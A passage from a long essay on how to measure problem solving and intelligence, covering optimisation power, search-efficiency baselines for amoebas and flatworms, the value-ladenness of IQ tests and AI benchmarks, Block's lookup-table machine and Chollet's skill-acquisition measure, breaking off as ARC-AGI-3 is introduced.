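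The pool of 2,700 is also an assumption, and it favours the random searcher by limiting the search to genes that respond to barium. If the searcher had to choose ten from all 138,026 transcripts, the same arithmetic would give a score of about 38.

The baseline also assumes that partial success doesn't help. A cell with nine of the ten changes is no better off than a cell with none, just as a silent lock gives no sign that two digits are right. If instead each change helped a little by itself and the cells kept whatever helped, 100,000 cells could test all 2,700 genes in a single 30-hour round, and the worms, at 37 days, would score about −1.5. That version of the problem is unrealistically easy, and Chis-Ciure and Levin could fairly reply that a searcher which keeps its successes is no longer blind. But natural selection among cells would also keep successes, and few people would credit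 the worm with much intelligence for that.

The measure is meant to place amoebas, flatworms and the cerebral cortex on one axis, but its two examples don't yet achieve this. The amoeba's baseline comes from the movements of real cells, while the flatworm's comes from an imaginary search through a list of combinations. Because the baselines differ, the amoeba's score of 2 and the flatworm's score of 21 don't show that the flatworm is 19 orders of magnitude better at anything. The detailed problem spaces don't help much either. The amoeba's includes some 500 patches of membrane and a horizon of about one step, but the calculation of its score uses neither.

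### Credit for brute force, wealth and luck

Most published objections concern optimisation power, which has been around longer. In *How to measure optimisation power* (2012), an online discussion, one critic complained that the measure gives the highest score to a "brain-dead algorithm". Exhaustive search always finds the best outcome given enough time, and the formula does not take time into account.

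A defender replied that the score applies to a whole system, including its hardware and the time it has. Suppose each try at the lock takes ten seconds and the owner will be back in an hour. The solver who counts up from 000 has time for 360 tries, which open the lock 36 per cent of the time, and scores 3.6 bits on average. The listener needs five minutes at most and still scores 10 bits.

The critic objected that the same program would then get one score with ten minutes and another with ten years. The defender accepted this but said it is a problem only for someone who wants to score an algorithm apart from any machine or deadline. That seems right, though it means a tester has to report the deadline along with the score.

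Another participant compared two tasks. In one, a program is given two numbers and must find what to add to the first to get the second. In the other, it must find values for the variables in a long logical formula that make the formula true. Subtraction solves the first task at once, but nobody knows a method that is fast on every case of the second. Yet a tester can choose examples of each task that a random guess is equally likely to solve, and a pocket calculator then scores as many bits as a program that could solve any logical formula.

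This objection also applies to search efficiency. If random search takes the same number of steps in both cases and both programs answer in one step, their scores are equal too. Yudkowsky replied to a similar comment that difficulty depends on the method of search, so one mind may easily solve a problem that defeats another. He wanted a measure that did not assume any particular method. The reply is good, but in making it he concedes that neither score measures how hard a problem is for anything except a random guesser.

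People rarely use random guessing as their standard. Yudkowsky suggests that people give little credit for a solution that seems obvious to them, even if a chimpanzee could never find it, because they measure from what they can do without effort. He thinks this is one reason many people said AI had made no progress. They compared programs with humans, and programs of the time often did worse.

**Wealth and easy surroundings.** A commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out that wealth and power also enable people to achieve unlikely goals. A rich man who pays a locksmith to open the lock also gets 10 bits. Yudkowsky replied that he did not equate raw bits with intelligence. According to a summary of *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization* (2008), which he published the next day, measuring intelligence requires dividing optimisation power by the resources needed, or by the earlier optimisation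 that went into the system. If tries are the resource, the listener on the clicking lock averages 0.6 bits per try and the solver who counts upwards averages 0.02.

Dividing by earlier optimisation is harder. Yudkowsky notes that the programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue could regard the machine as a single effort, although it had to search for its moves again in every game. A tester would have to decide how much of the programmers' work to count towards each game.

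It is also not always clear what counts as a resource. A commenter on *Economic Definition of Intelligence* (2008) argued that something is a resource only if spending it means giving up something else, which depends on what one ultimately wants. For example, a burglar with a free night gives up little by making another attempt at a lock, while a locksmith with customers waiting gives up a fee. A tester can settle this by stating in the problem which resources count and how much, just as she states the goal.

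Combining several costs into one score requires weighting them, for example by deciding how many minutes equal one ruined lock. *A Matter of Time* (2026) proposes a measure of how efficiently a system acquires skills while staying alive, which adds together the costs of data, energy, development and time. The paper recommends publishing the separate costs beside the single score, so that readers can tell whether a conclusion depends on the weights. Chis-Ciure and Levin's formula also allows costs to be measured in energy, but they count only seconds in both of their examples.

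### How much better is better?

Optimisation power depends only on how outcomes are ranked, not on how much better one is than another. Suppose a burglar's possible takings are £0, £90 and £100, each equally likely by default. Taking £90 for certain scores 0.58 bits, because two of the three outcomes are at least as good. A coin toss between £100 and nothing scores an average of 0.79 bits but brings in an average of only £50, so higher optimisation power does not always go with a better expected result.

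*Towards Measures of Optimisation* explores versions of the measure that use utilities, numbers for how much each outcome is worth to somebody. This is difficult because utilities, like temperatures in Celsius or Fahrenheit, have no natural zero or unit. One candidate takes the outcomes at least as good as the one achieved and uses their share of the default expected utility instead of their share of the default probability. If utility is money, taking the £100 scores 0.93 bits. If the burglar also counts £100 kept at home, the three outcomes change from £0, £90 and £100 to £100, £190 and £200, and the same theft scores 1.29 bits.

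Measuring every utility from the worst outcome removes this problem but creates another. If the list of outcomes also includes a fine of a million pounds that has no chance of happening, the score for taking the £100 changes from 0.93 bits to 1.58. Under the post's definition, the score in this example rises towards Yudkowsky's original figure, although the post states that such an addition can make the score as low as one likes. The objection holds either way, because an outcome that can't happen should not affect the score.

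John Wentworth's alternative converts utilities into probabilities, so that maximising expected utility becomes the same as minimising the average length of a coded description. According to the post, each extra unit of utility then counts as one extra bit, so a burglar who counts utility in pence would gain a hundred times as many bits as one who counts it in pounds.

These failures have a general cause. We might require that a measure not depend on the choice of zero and unit, change smoothly, rise whenever expected utility rises, equal zero when expected utility stays the same, and average properly over uncertain outcomes. Any measure that meets all these conditions is expected utility itself, with a particular zero and unit. It may be a perfectly good measure, but it adds no information to the utilities used to calculate it.

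It is also doubtful whether a measure of problem solving should use utilities. A burglar might earn more from a dull job than from a difficult robbery. The job should score higher if the score measures how much he gains, but the robbery should if it measures how unlikely his success was. Yudkowsky's ranking is cruder than a utility function, but it leaves out the amount of benefit, which is an advantage for someone who only wants to describe problem solving.

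### The choice of baseline

Commenters on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* doubted whether a default distribution could be objective. One imagined two buttons, one that produces the best possible world and another that produces a taco. Pressing the first scores vastly more bits, though both are equally easy to press. The same commenter noted that a taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert, so the score can reflect the surroundings more than the person.

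One remedy is a default that takes the surroundings into account. With the two buttons, a random press gives the best world half the time, so pressing the right one scores one bit. The participant replied that finding the correct default is "the entire problem", because it requires knowing how hard each outcome is to reach in each place, which is roughly what the measure was supposed to quantify.

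Others worried that these measures, like Yudkowsky's compression test, depend on what the observer knows, since a program that someone fully understands might seem to have no optimisation power left. A defender replied that the default should describe what would happen if no optimiser were present, whatever the observer believes. This answers the worry only if the observer can imagine removing the solver and leaving everything else unchanged. That is easy enough with a lock but not with a worm, because the stem cells that would do the random searching are part of the worm.

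A systematic search can replace the random one as the baseline. *Learning to Trace Seiberg Dualities* (2026) tests programs that look for paths between equivalent descriptions of theories in physics. It compares them with breadth-first search, which examines everything one step away, then everything two steps away, and so on. It multiplies efficiency by accuracy, so an unsolved case scores zero, and separately compares each program's search with the fewest steps that could have found the path. The choice of baseline affects the results here as well, because the work required by breadth-first search rises and falls as the paths get longer, and the programs' efficiency ratios rise and fall with it.

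A measure can do without a random solver as its baseline. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) divides the logarithm of the number of independent outputs a system can produce by the system's description length. A table of the hundred products of single digits scores about 0.01, because it stores every answer separately. A short multiplication program scores higher as the numbers get longer, because the program stays the same size. The score still depends on the chosen domain and level of description. Choi notes that a brain described by its synapses and its speech is a different system from the same brain described by its molecules and the proteins they fold, and considers this a correct feature of the measure.

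Chis-Ciure and Levin acknowledge that their own measure, search efficiency, is only as good as its random baseline, and that specifying the baseline is itself a matter of inference. For a circuit of 10,000 neurons and a million synapses, the random walk could be over synapse strengths, firing rates or whole sequences of spikes. They correctly say that this choice adds a constant to the score, but the constant can be large. Changing the baseline for the flatworm added or removed more than ten units, while the amoeba's entire score is about two.

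### A modelling assumption or a value?

Neither formula contains the word "intelligence". Yudkowsky calls his figure the foundation of his view of intelligence, "or to be precise, optimization power", and reserves "intelligence" for efficient optimisation across many domains. Chis-Ciure and Levin present search efficiency as a way to measure intelligence. They use William James's definition of intelligence, reaching a fixed goal by variable means, but their calculation for the amoeba involves one goal and one means. They also challenge sceptics to say what cognition is, if it isn't what they have measured. A sceptic doesn't have to answer to accept that the amoeba reached its food about 175 times sooner than a specified random walker would have.

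Whether the choice of that walker is a value judgement depends on what would settle a disagreement about it. If two biologists disagree about how many genes a flatworm must change to grow a tolerant head, they disagree about a fact, and they could test it by blocking genes in various combinations and seeing which worms still grow one. The wall behind the amoeba is also a matter of fact, at least for a particular dish. These modelling assumptions may be badly wrong, but that doesn't make them value judgements.

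No experiment could show whether a random guesser at a lock should remember its earlier guesses. The tester has to choose, but the choice need not imply approval of anything, much like choosing sea level as the zero for the heights of mountains. A tester can report 1.8 against a guesser that may repeat guesses and 1.5 against one that may not, and a reader who prefers the other baseline can convert the score. A score becomes misleading when it is reported without its baseline. For example, "sextillion-fold more efficient" compares flatworms with an imaginary search for ten genes, but a reader who sees only the phrase could take it as a fact about flatworms alone.

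The choice of which resource to count is harder to treat as a convention. Suppose one researcher counts the days until a worm has a new head and another counts the energy it uses. They could agree on everything the worms did and on how the random search works, and still rank two worms in opposite orders. Each ranking is accurate for the resource it uses. To say which worm solved the problem better, the researchers have to decide whether time or energy matters more, and comparing the worms with chance doesn't settle that.

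## The view that values cannot be removed from the measure

Some philosophers and AI researchers think that every test of ability involves choices like the one between counting time and counting energy. They claim that somebody's idea of what is worthwhile shapes the tasks, the scoring and the name of the property before anyone counts anything. Not all of them regard this as a fault. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li argue that benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks and scoring rules for comparing AI systems, cannot be value-neutral and that nobody should want them to be.

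### Knowing which cases a word covers

The most general argument for this view is about words. The philosopher John McDowell published it in 1981, and others have since applied it to thick concepts, which describe and evaluate at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the word "lewd" as an example. With that word, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that "lewd" combines a purely descriptive part, which fixes what the word applies to, with a separate attitude of disapproval.
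2. Then somebody who had no understanding of the disapproval could still learn the descriptive part, and could sort new cases exactly as competent speakers do.
3. Nobody could do this, because an outsider who doesn't understand the disapproval can't tell which new cases the speakers will call lewd.
4. So "lewd" does not divide into a description that fixes its application and a separate attitude.

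The argument depends mostly on step 3. A visitor who sees nothing indecent in any display of the body, and cannot imagine how anyone else does, could memorise everything the locals have called lewd so far. But he would have to guess whether they would call a new dance or joke lewd. Similarly, people struggle to say what all the ways of being cruel have in common without using their understanding of cruelty. Philosophers including Hilary Putnam and Bernard Williams held that the description and the evaluation in such concepts cannot be separated.

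If "clever" works like this, a list of tasks cannot replace it. A researcher in Usenge might know every child's score on every existing test and still be unable to predict which new skill the families there would count as clever, if she didn't know what they admired. A researcher who has given up the word "intelligent" can accept this. She has more reason to worry about whether applying the word "solved" also depends on values, as applying "lewd" does.

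One can resist the argument's conclusion. Stephan Burton suggests that a selfish act is one that is bad in a certain way because of some particular instance of putting oneself first. Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka analyse "distributively just" similarly. On their account, a just distribution is good and has certain features that make any distribution with them good, but the word's meaning does not specify those features. Both analyses separate the descriptive part from the evaluative part. Yet an outsider who learned only the descriptive part would not know which acts are selfish or which distributions are just.

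These replies may well be right about meaning, but they don't help a tester much. Their way of separating the two parts still lets the evaluation help decide where the word applies, and a tester's whole job is to decide where a word such as "solved" applies.

Step 3 is false of many goals, which does help the tester. Somebody who sees no point in opening locks can tell an open shackle from a closed one as well as any locksmith. The argument also establishes less than people sometimes think. The outsider only has to understand the evaluation, which is easier than sharing it. An anthropologist who has lived in a village for years might accurately predict what people there will call lewd without disapproving of any of it.

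### What goes into a test

Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li find values at three points in making a measure. Designers have to define what they are measuring, choose standards of validity, and work within the effects of earlier choices.

Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon produced the first IQ test in 1905 to help institutions identify pupils with learning difficulties, and that purpose helped determine which abilities it tested. Lewis Terman adapted the test at Stanford University in 1916, and in 1937 he and Maud Merrill published a revision in two forms, L and M. According to the Science Museum Group, they intended it to be more reliable, more objective and better standardised. While the revision was in press, Time magazine reported that testers had used the older version on some 250,000 Americans in the previous year, most of them presumably schoolchildren, and that the test was meant to pick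 out exceptional children who might need exceptional schooling.

In *Measuring Intelligence*, the book that introduced the revision, Terman and Merrill reported that early on they had dropped a few trial items on which boys' and girls' performance differed most, because these items were probably unfair.

The choice of items can affect how boys and girls compare on a test. Suppose a test has ten items, each worth one point. Boys and girls do equally well on eight, and girls pass each of the other two 20 percentage points more often. Girls then average 0.4 points more than boys. If the tester drops the two items, the difference falls to zero, although no child has become better or worse at anything. If instead one of the two items favours girls and the other favours boys by the same amount, the averages are equal with or without them, but dropping them hides that boys and girls are good at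 different things.

Equal averages on a test built this way are weak evidence that boys and girls are equally intelligent, because the selection of items removed some of the evidence against it. This does not show that Terman and Merrill chose badly, since keeping the removed items would also have been a choice and could have made a difference in upbringing look like a difference in intelligence.

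Calling an item "unfair" could mean that it depends on experience that one sex gets more of, such as handling tools. That is a factual claim, which a psychologist could test by giving both sexes the same practice. "Unfair" could also mean that the item favours one sex when a proper test of intelligence ought not to, and no count of passes and failures can support or refute that principle. A tester who applied the same principle to rich and poor children would shrink the gap between their scores too, and would need a reason for treating the two gaps alike or differently.

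Designers of AI benchmarks make similar choices. SuperGLUE, a benchmark from 2019, averaged a program's scores on eight language tasks to measure progress towards general-purpose language understanding. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li follow critics who complained that the designers of such benchmarks chose tasks largely for convenience. HELM, a later benchmark, started from a list of uses that its designers thought socially important. The list included toxic language detection, which SuperGLUE did not, and the designers described it as incomplete and open to revision. Adding toxicity detection to the list can raise or lower a program's average even though the program has not changed.

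The difficulty also affects people who set out to be neutral. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) examines definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine whose abilities rival a human's. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by performance at "most economically valuable work", which gives other work less importance. Another definition requires a machine to walk into an ordinary American home and make coffee, and a test for a related idea requires it to turn $100,000 into $1 million within months. In *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 proposal, Morris and colleagues began by asking only for a common language in which to compare systems. But such a language needs a list of tasks, and they went on to argue that the tasks should reflect what people value, including things other than money. They also left out physical tasks, without much explanation.

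Standards of validity raise the same question less directly. A program may do well on random examples from the collection it learned from and badly on everything else. A designer can't test it on everything else, so she has to choose what to test. She might check whether a program that handles American English also handles other varieties, or whether one that labels toxic comments in one country can do so in another. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li argue that her choice will depend on where she wants the program to work.

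The effects of earlier choices are harder to see in a score. If a school gives its high scorers better teaching, their later scores may rise, and people may attribute to ability a difference that the teaching helped produce. Something similar can happen to computing methods. Benchmarks that suit neural networks attract money, hardware and software to neural networks, which then do better on the next benchmark. Nobody knows how well Bayesian models, which work by updating probabilities, would do on the same problems if researchers had put as much effort into them. People would record the same scores whether they regretted this history or welcomed it, but the scores are poor evidence of what the neglected methods could have achieved.

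### Mixed claims

In *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, the philosopher Alexandrova defines a "mixed claim" as an empirical claim about a cause or a correlation in which the definition of at least one variable presupposes a moral, prudential, political or aesthetic judgement. (A prudential judgement is about what is good for the person in question.) One of her examples is the finding that long commutes are associated with lower well-being. Commuting time is a number of minutes, but to measure well-being a psychologist has to adopt some view of what it is for a life to go well.

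Psychologists define well-being in at least three ways, as a good balance of pleasant over unpleasant emotions, as satisfaction with one's life, or as flourishing, which includes things like competence and a sense of meaning. Each definition rules out certain findings in advance. A researcher who uses life-satisfaction questionnaires can never find that a constant complainer's life is going well, and one who adds up pleasant and unpleasant feelings can never find that a tortured artist is doing well, even if she warmly endorses her own life.

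A claim about problem solving is mixed if the definition of one of its terms includes a value judgement. "Missing a night's sleep makes people worse at solving problems" is mixed if the psychologist defined "solving problems" as doing tasks chosen because they matter in life. "People who miss a night's sleep need more tries to open a lock" is not mixed, because nobody needs a view of the good life to count tries.

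Nagel wanted to separate judging whether a case meets a standard from approving of the standard. He proposes that researchers state their definition as a condition: "If well-being is life satisfaction, then long commutes go with lower well-being." Alexandrova thinks this only moves the value judgement elsewhere, since somebody still has to choose the definition. Researchers could use the community's own idea of well-being, but communities disagree. They could try every definition, but there are far too many, including well-being as knowledge of God. They could leave the choice to philosophers or voters, but Alexandrova objects that evaluative decisions keep coming up during the research, such as which kinds of parental involvement are healthy. She also thinks that leaving the choice to others wastes what scientists have learned. Developmental psychologists, for example, came to regard attachment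 as crucial to a child's well-being partly because they knew what institutions do to orphans.

In *Can the science of well-being be value free?*, Alexandrova describes meeting scientists who say their job is to relate people's experiences to things like personality and income, not to work out what well-being truly is. She calls this a big mistake.

Peters (2020), in *Values in science*, defends the conditional form, mainly by arguing that once a definition is explicit, whether the result holds doesn't depend on whether the researcher endorses the values behind it. He argues that a researcher could use the definition most people in a community accept, and report how many accept it. She could also pick a definition because nobody has studied it yet, which requires only an interest in thorough research. He adds that philosophers who were good at choosing definitions would listen to what scientists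 know about orphans.

Peters seems to be right about endorsement. The example of the orphans suggests that psychologists are well placed to choose a definition of well-being, but not that a result obtained with the definition would change if they stopped believing in it. Alexandrova's point about recurring decisions is harder to answer. Readers can easily remember one "if" at the start of a finding, but a long study might need dozens, and few readers will remember them all.

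### Problems that take judgement to mark

A researcher who defines well-being explicitly can at least score a questionnaire. But for some problems, nobody can tell whether a proposal solves the problem without judging how good the proposal is.

Hasselberger and Lott (2023), in *Where lies the grail?*, contrast narrowly and broadly defined tasks. Locking a door is narrow, because a person knows exactly what success is before starting. Hosting a good party is broad, because the host starts with only some idea of what she wants, and part of her skill is working out what would make this party good for these guests. Her choices of food and company are part of what makes the party good, rather than steps towards a separate result that an observer could check afterwards.

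They also argue that skill at narrow tasks is not enough for practical intelligence. One of their examples is a man who makes excellent omelettes and keeps making them while his house burns down. Another is a cook who sells a wedding ring to buy eggs, which gets him the eggs but is foolish in ordinary circumstances. In their view, acting intelligently includes recognising what matters in a situation, so it cannot be value-neutral.

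A tester can agree with all of this and still measure the first cook. If nine of his ten omelettes are good by some stated standard of thickness and temperature, the fire doesn't change that. Hasselberger and Lott accept that he is efficient at the task and deny only that he is acting intelligently. The wedding ring is a harder case. A tester could remove "sell the ring" from the permitted moves, but no list could include every foolish way to get eggs, and recognising the ones the list missed takes the same good sense that the test leaves out.

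The difficulty is easiest to see when the problem is to find a fair settlement. Two sisters inherit £90,000. One nursed their mother for six years, while the other has three children and very little money. A mediator proposes to pay the first sister £5,000 for each year of nursing and divide the rest equally, which gives her £60,000 and her sister £30,000. Someone who thinks that care deserves payment will probably say that the mediator has solved the problem. Someone who thinks that siblings should inherit equally will disagree, and so will someone who would give more to the sister in greater need.

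Elstein and Hurka's analysis of "distributively just" explains why. The tester knows from the descriptive part of "fair" to look at how the mediator divided the money. But to judge whether the division is fair, the tester also has to know which features make a division good, and the sisters are likely to dispute that.

The tester could easily replace "fair" with a condition anyone can check, such as "both sisters sign within a week", but a mediator might meet it by frightening the poorer sister into signing. "Neither would rather have the other's share" is also checkable and has some claim to capture fairness. In this case, though, only equal shares are likely to satisfy it, so anyone who adopts it as the meaning of "fair" has sided with equal division.

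### The same tasks and the same scoring rule

A long-standing reply to all these arguments is that researchers' moral and cultural values guide what they study but should not decide which claims they accept. Alexandrova associates both parts of this reply with the sociologist Max Weber.

We can test the reply by asking whether two people with opposed values would record the same score if they had the same tasks and scoring rule. They would for a single problem with a stated success condition. For example, a burglar's accomplice and the burglar's victim would both count 17 tries.

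Schroeder (2024) says in *Theoretical Unification of the Fractured Aspects of Information* that "problem" and "solution" lack a clear and objective meaning, and that what one culture prizes as a wise solution may look stupid in another. He mentions the Gordian knot, which held an ox-cart in place. In the popular story, Alexander the Great cut the knot with his sword. In another version, he pulled out a pin, found the ends of the rope and untied it. But an admirer and an enemy of Alexander could agree about whether the cart came free and whether the rope was still whole. They might disagree about whether cutting was allowed, but describing the permitted moves beforehand would settle that.

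Schroeder also points out that mathematicians have changed their minds about what counts as a correct proof. Some once rejected proofs that a thing exists if the proof gave no way of finding it. Mathematicians who disagree about such proofs can still agree that a particular argument is valid under rules that allow them and invalid under rules that don't. Schroeder is right that the words "problem" and "solution" don't supply a scoring rule by themselves, but that doesn't mean nobody can write one.

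The reply is weaker when the testers choose their own tasks. Suppose one tests people on locks and logic puzzles, and the other tests them on quarrels and crying babies. Each can score the other's tasks accurately, but they may rank the same people differently, much as they would if they gave the same tasks different weights. This is no problem for Weber as long as each tester reports which tasks she used. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li allow for the sake of argument that there are value-neutral facts, but claim that people need values to choose which of those facts are worth finding. But if both testers publish their results as "problem-solving ability", readers will take them for competing answers to one question.

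Two psychologists with opposite views about fairness between the sexes should record the same IQ for the same answers if they both use the finished Stanford-Binet and its scoring manual. But if each built a test by choosing from the trial items, they might report different gaps between boys and girls. Their values would then have changed the published answer to "How much do boys and girls differ in intelligence?", though not the record of how the children did on any given set of items.

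Pass marks bring in values in another way. Suppose a hundred burglars each spend an hour on a new lock, and three open it. The manufacturer calls a lock secure if fewer than 5 per cent of burglars can open it in an hour, while an insurer insists on fewer than 1 per cent. The lock passes the manufacturer's standard and fails the insurer's, although both record the same three successes. Three successes in a hundred are also compatible with a true rate of anything from about 1 to 8 per cent, so even people who accept the 5 per cent standard have to decide how sure they need to be that the lock meets it, and a householder with a lot to lose will want more evidence than a manufacturer who wants to sell locks.

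Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk. They say the harm a mistake would do should affect how much evidence people demand before they accept a claim. Alexandrova gives the example of a drug that may cause heart attacks, where fairly weak evidence could be enough to accept that it does. If this is right, values affect which claims people accept, which is more than Weber allows in his reply. A tester can avoid much of the difficulty by publishing "three in a hundred", with the range of uncertainty, and leaving the word "secure" to others. Those others will still need a standard for "secure", which they can't get from the tester's figures.

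The reply fails for a problem like "find a fair settlement", at least until someone adds a success condition. Two testers with opposed views of inheritance could both read the figures of £60,000 and £30,000 correctly, yet one would record a success and the other a failure. The tester could appoint ten judges and count the mediator as successful if seven of them call the settlement fair. Everyone could then agree on the score, but it would measure skill at finding settlements that these judges call fair. A mediator who knew the judges well could score higher without treating the sisters any more fairly.

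### Keeping a mixed claim objective

Alexandrova wants researchers to guard against two dangers in particular, not to give up on such measures. "Imposition" happens when researchers build in a view of well-being that the people they study have good reason to reject. "Inattention" happens when they don't notice that they have built one in. As an example of inattention, she cites a British Treasury economist who reportedly said that cost-benefit analysis is simply what evaluation means.

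Alexandrova accepts one version of the rule that values shouldn't decide results. Once researchers have made all their value decisions about measures, methods and the amount of evidence they need, no further moral or political preference should affect whether they accept a hypothesis. Under this rule, a tester who admires the mediator may not mark a failed settlement as a success. But the rule doesn't correct a definition of "fair" that was bad from the start, so Alexandrova adds three more. Researchers should bring to light the value judgements in their methods and measures, check whether those judgements stay the same whichever side people take in their disagreements, and consult the people concerned.

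A tester of mediators could apply all three. If her scoring rule counts only equal shares as fair, she would first say so. She would then look for verdicts that don't depend on the dispute. A settlement that gave all £90,000 to the mediator's brother would be unfair whether one cares about equality, nursing or need, so she could record it as a failure without taking a side. People with these different priorities would not agree on whether the division into £60,000 and £30,000 is fair, so for cases like that she would have to ask people such as the sisters what they think a settlement should achieve.

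Peters doubts that objectivity requires this last step. He thinks that if a small scientific elite studied well-being under some obscure theory and always named the theory, the public would have good moral grounds for complaint, but the findings could still be perfectly objective. He is probably right about findings that are stated as conditional on a theory. The tester might report that a mediator produced equal shares in eight cases out of ten, and nobody needs to consult the sisters to check that. But if the tester reports that the mediator reached a fair settlement in eight cases out of ten, the sister who did the nursing has a reason to object, and the tester cannot answer her by citing the count of equal shares.

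## The view that the way a problem is solved matters

A lock manufacturer keeps a list of serial numbers and codes. A thief who steals the list can open any of the firm's locks on the first try, while a burglar who listens for clicks needs 16.5 tries on average. The two have equal optimisation power, and the thief has the higher search efficiency. Yet many people would say that only the burglar solved a problem. They care about how a solver reached the goal, and a tester can state the goal, the scoring rule and every value behind them without recording the solver's method.

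### A machine with every answer stored

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described an extreme version of something like the stolen list. He imagined a machine that holds typed conversations of up to an hour. Its programmers have listed every possible conversation of that length in which one side's remarks are all sensible. When a person types a remark, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After the person replies, it finds the conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on. Whatever the person types, the machine gives a sensible answer.

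Block concludes that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", because all the intelligence it shows belongs to its programmers. By intelligence he means having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than somebody else. If he is right, a list of what a system can do is not enough to establish that it is intelligent, because intelligence also depends on how the system produces its behaviour. He doesn't require the process to resemble a human one. Martians who thought quite differently from us could still be intelligent, and so could a machine whose designers gave it general methods of learning.

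Block compares his machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once, with White against one and Black against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board. The man plays brilliantly in both games, but this is no evidence that he is good at chess.

Nobody could build the machine. By a rough estimate that Block discusses, there are 10^15 meaningful twenty-word sentences, so a conversation of 100 sentences could go 10^1500 ways, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, so his counterexample only has to be possible in principle. Critics could add that an intelligent system must avoid such an explosion of possibilities, but that would be a condition on how the system works, which is what Block wanted them to accept.

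In *Intelligent Behaviour*, Coelho Mollo still defends a purely behavioural account. He counts a system as intelligent if its behaviour is, often enough, general, flexible, goal-directed and adaptive. He offers this as a working description for scientists, not a strict definition, and expects it to fail in contrived cases like Block's. That is a reasonable policy for someone who studies crows or robots, but it doesn't refute Block's argument about the concept of intelligence.

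Duncker's definition already excludes the thief from problem solving, because he has a way to reach the goal before he starts. But it isn't always clear who already has a way. A solver who counts up from 000 has a method that cannot fail, yet most people would still say that he has to find the code. It would help to know how much of the answer each solver had at the start.

### Skill that developers can buy

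*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) proposes a way to calculate this. François Chollet, an AI researcher, objects that developers can give a program skill at almost any task by building in knowledge of the task or by training the program on enormous amounts of data. For example, a program could store a vast number of situations from a video game, each with a good response, and look up the stored situation nearest to the one on the screen. With enough examples, it would play superbly but be useless at a different game. This program resembles Block's machine, except that somebody could build it.

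Chollet thinks that people misjudge such programs because they reason from the human case. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have been able to learn, and could probably have learned other things. A chess program may have got its skill from its programmers. He therefore wants to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skill. His formula uses four main quantities for each task:

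- Skill is the average score that the system's finished program for the task would get on new situations. The tester sets a level of skill that counts as solving the task.
- Prior knowledge is the share of the shortest adequate solution that the system contained before it practised. Chollet measures this share by description length.
- Experience is the amount of relevant new information in the practice, relative to the length of the same solution. Information the system has already absorbed does not count again, but information it failed to absorb does.
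- Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that would still be missing if one had both the starting system and the shortest program that would have done perfectly in practice. (Chollet's sentence describes the share that these two explain, but his formula gives the share they leave unexplained.)

The score for one task is skill multiplied by generalisation difficulty, divided by prior knowledge plus experience. Chollet then weights this score by the value of the task and by how likely the system is to get the practice it needs, and averages over all the tasks. He calls the pass level and the task values subjective, so his measure depends on somebody's priorities, like those Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li describe.

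Suppose two apprentice locksmiths both open nine out of ten new locks at the end of their training. Each began with prior knowledge of 0.2, and the generalisation difficulty is 0.6 for both. The first apprentice needed experience of only 0.3. The second kept missing the point of his lessons and had to repeat them, so his experience comes to 1.6. If the task has a value of 1, and both apprentices were certain to get the practice they needed, their scores are:

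- First apprentice: 0.9 × 0.6 ÷ (0.2 + 0.3) = 1.08
- Second apprentice: 0.9 × 0.6 ÷ (0.2 + 1.6) = 0.30

The two would score the same on a test with new locks, but by Chollet's measure the first is 3.6 times as efficient. The thief scores 0 on that measure because his list contains the whole solution, which makes his prior knowledge 1 and his generalisation difficulty 0.

The numbers in this example had to be invented because there is no general way to find the shortest program that does something. In practice, Chollet recommends taking systems that can learn the same tasks and start with similar knowledge, and comparing how much experience each needs to reach a fixed level of skill. A tester could do that for the apprentices by counting the practice locks each one needs.

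### What a fuller record can hold

Someone who wants to describe problem solving without praising it can accept most of this. Practice, prior knowledge, resources used and the novelty of the problems are further facts about a performance. "Opened nine new locks out of ten after practising on 40" and "opened nine new locks out of ten after practising on 4,000" describe different achievements, and neither is a compliment. The objection is a good reason to include these facts, since a record without them is too incomplete to show what happened, but it isn't a reason to bring back the word "intelligence".

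Chollet does use the word "intelligence", but says he isn't offering the one true definition. *On a measure of intelligence*, a 2024 commentary in the form of a dialogue, doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence is just efficiency in acquiring skills, but allows that such efficiency is one sign of it. The apprentices' figures are the same whether this efficiency is intelligence itself or only a sign of it.

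The tester can handle Block's argument similarly, by writing "retrieves replies that people wrote in advance" next to the machine's record of sensible answers. This description states the difference Block cares about, and people can agree on it even if they disagree about whether to call the machine intelligent.

Some people will still feel that something is missing, because they think solving a problem requires understanding it. Guan, in *Is AI intelligent because of its instrumental rationality?*, mentions students who get a mathematics problem right by blindly following a procedure they were taught. A tester can change the problem so that the procedure no longer works and see which students notice. If understanding always shows up in this way, she can measure it like any other capacity.

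Another of Block's machines, which has no stored replies, is harder to deal with. It starts from the position and speed of every particle in a person's body and calculates how they will move when light from a screen reaches the eyes. If it simulated a locksmith in this way and controlled a robot in front of a lock, it would turn the wheels just as the locksmith would, even on a lock nobody had seen before. No change to the problem would distinguish the machine from the locksmith. Block thinks the machine would still only be mimicking the locksmith, because it is actually calculating the paths of particles.

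The tester can record that too, along with the enormous amount of calculation involved. Someone could still object that opening a lock like this isn't solving anything, because the machine doesn't understand locks. Block says that his conversation machine lacks a certain "richness" of processing, but admits that he can't say much about what the richness is. Until somebody can, a tester can't check for it. There may be a real property here, perhaps related to meaning or conscious thought, that a measure of problem solving doesn't capture. People who think that the property is essential to solving can read "solved" in the tester's report as "reached the goal", which doesn't change the counts.

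### ARC-AGI-3

Chollet's 2019 paper came with a set of puzzles for testing his idea, and he later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation to run competitions on them. The third test in the series, ARC-AGI-3, appeared in March 2026. This test is a good case for the larger descriptive concept because its designers tried to control for practice and prior knowledge, and because the scores changed quickly.

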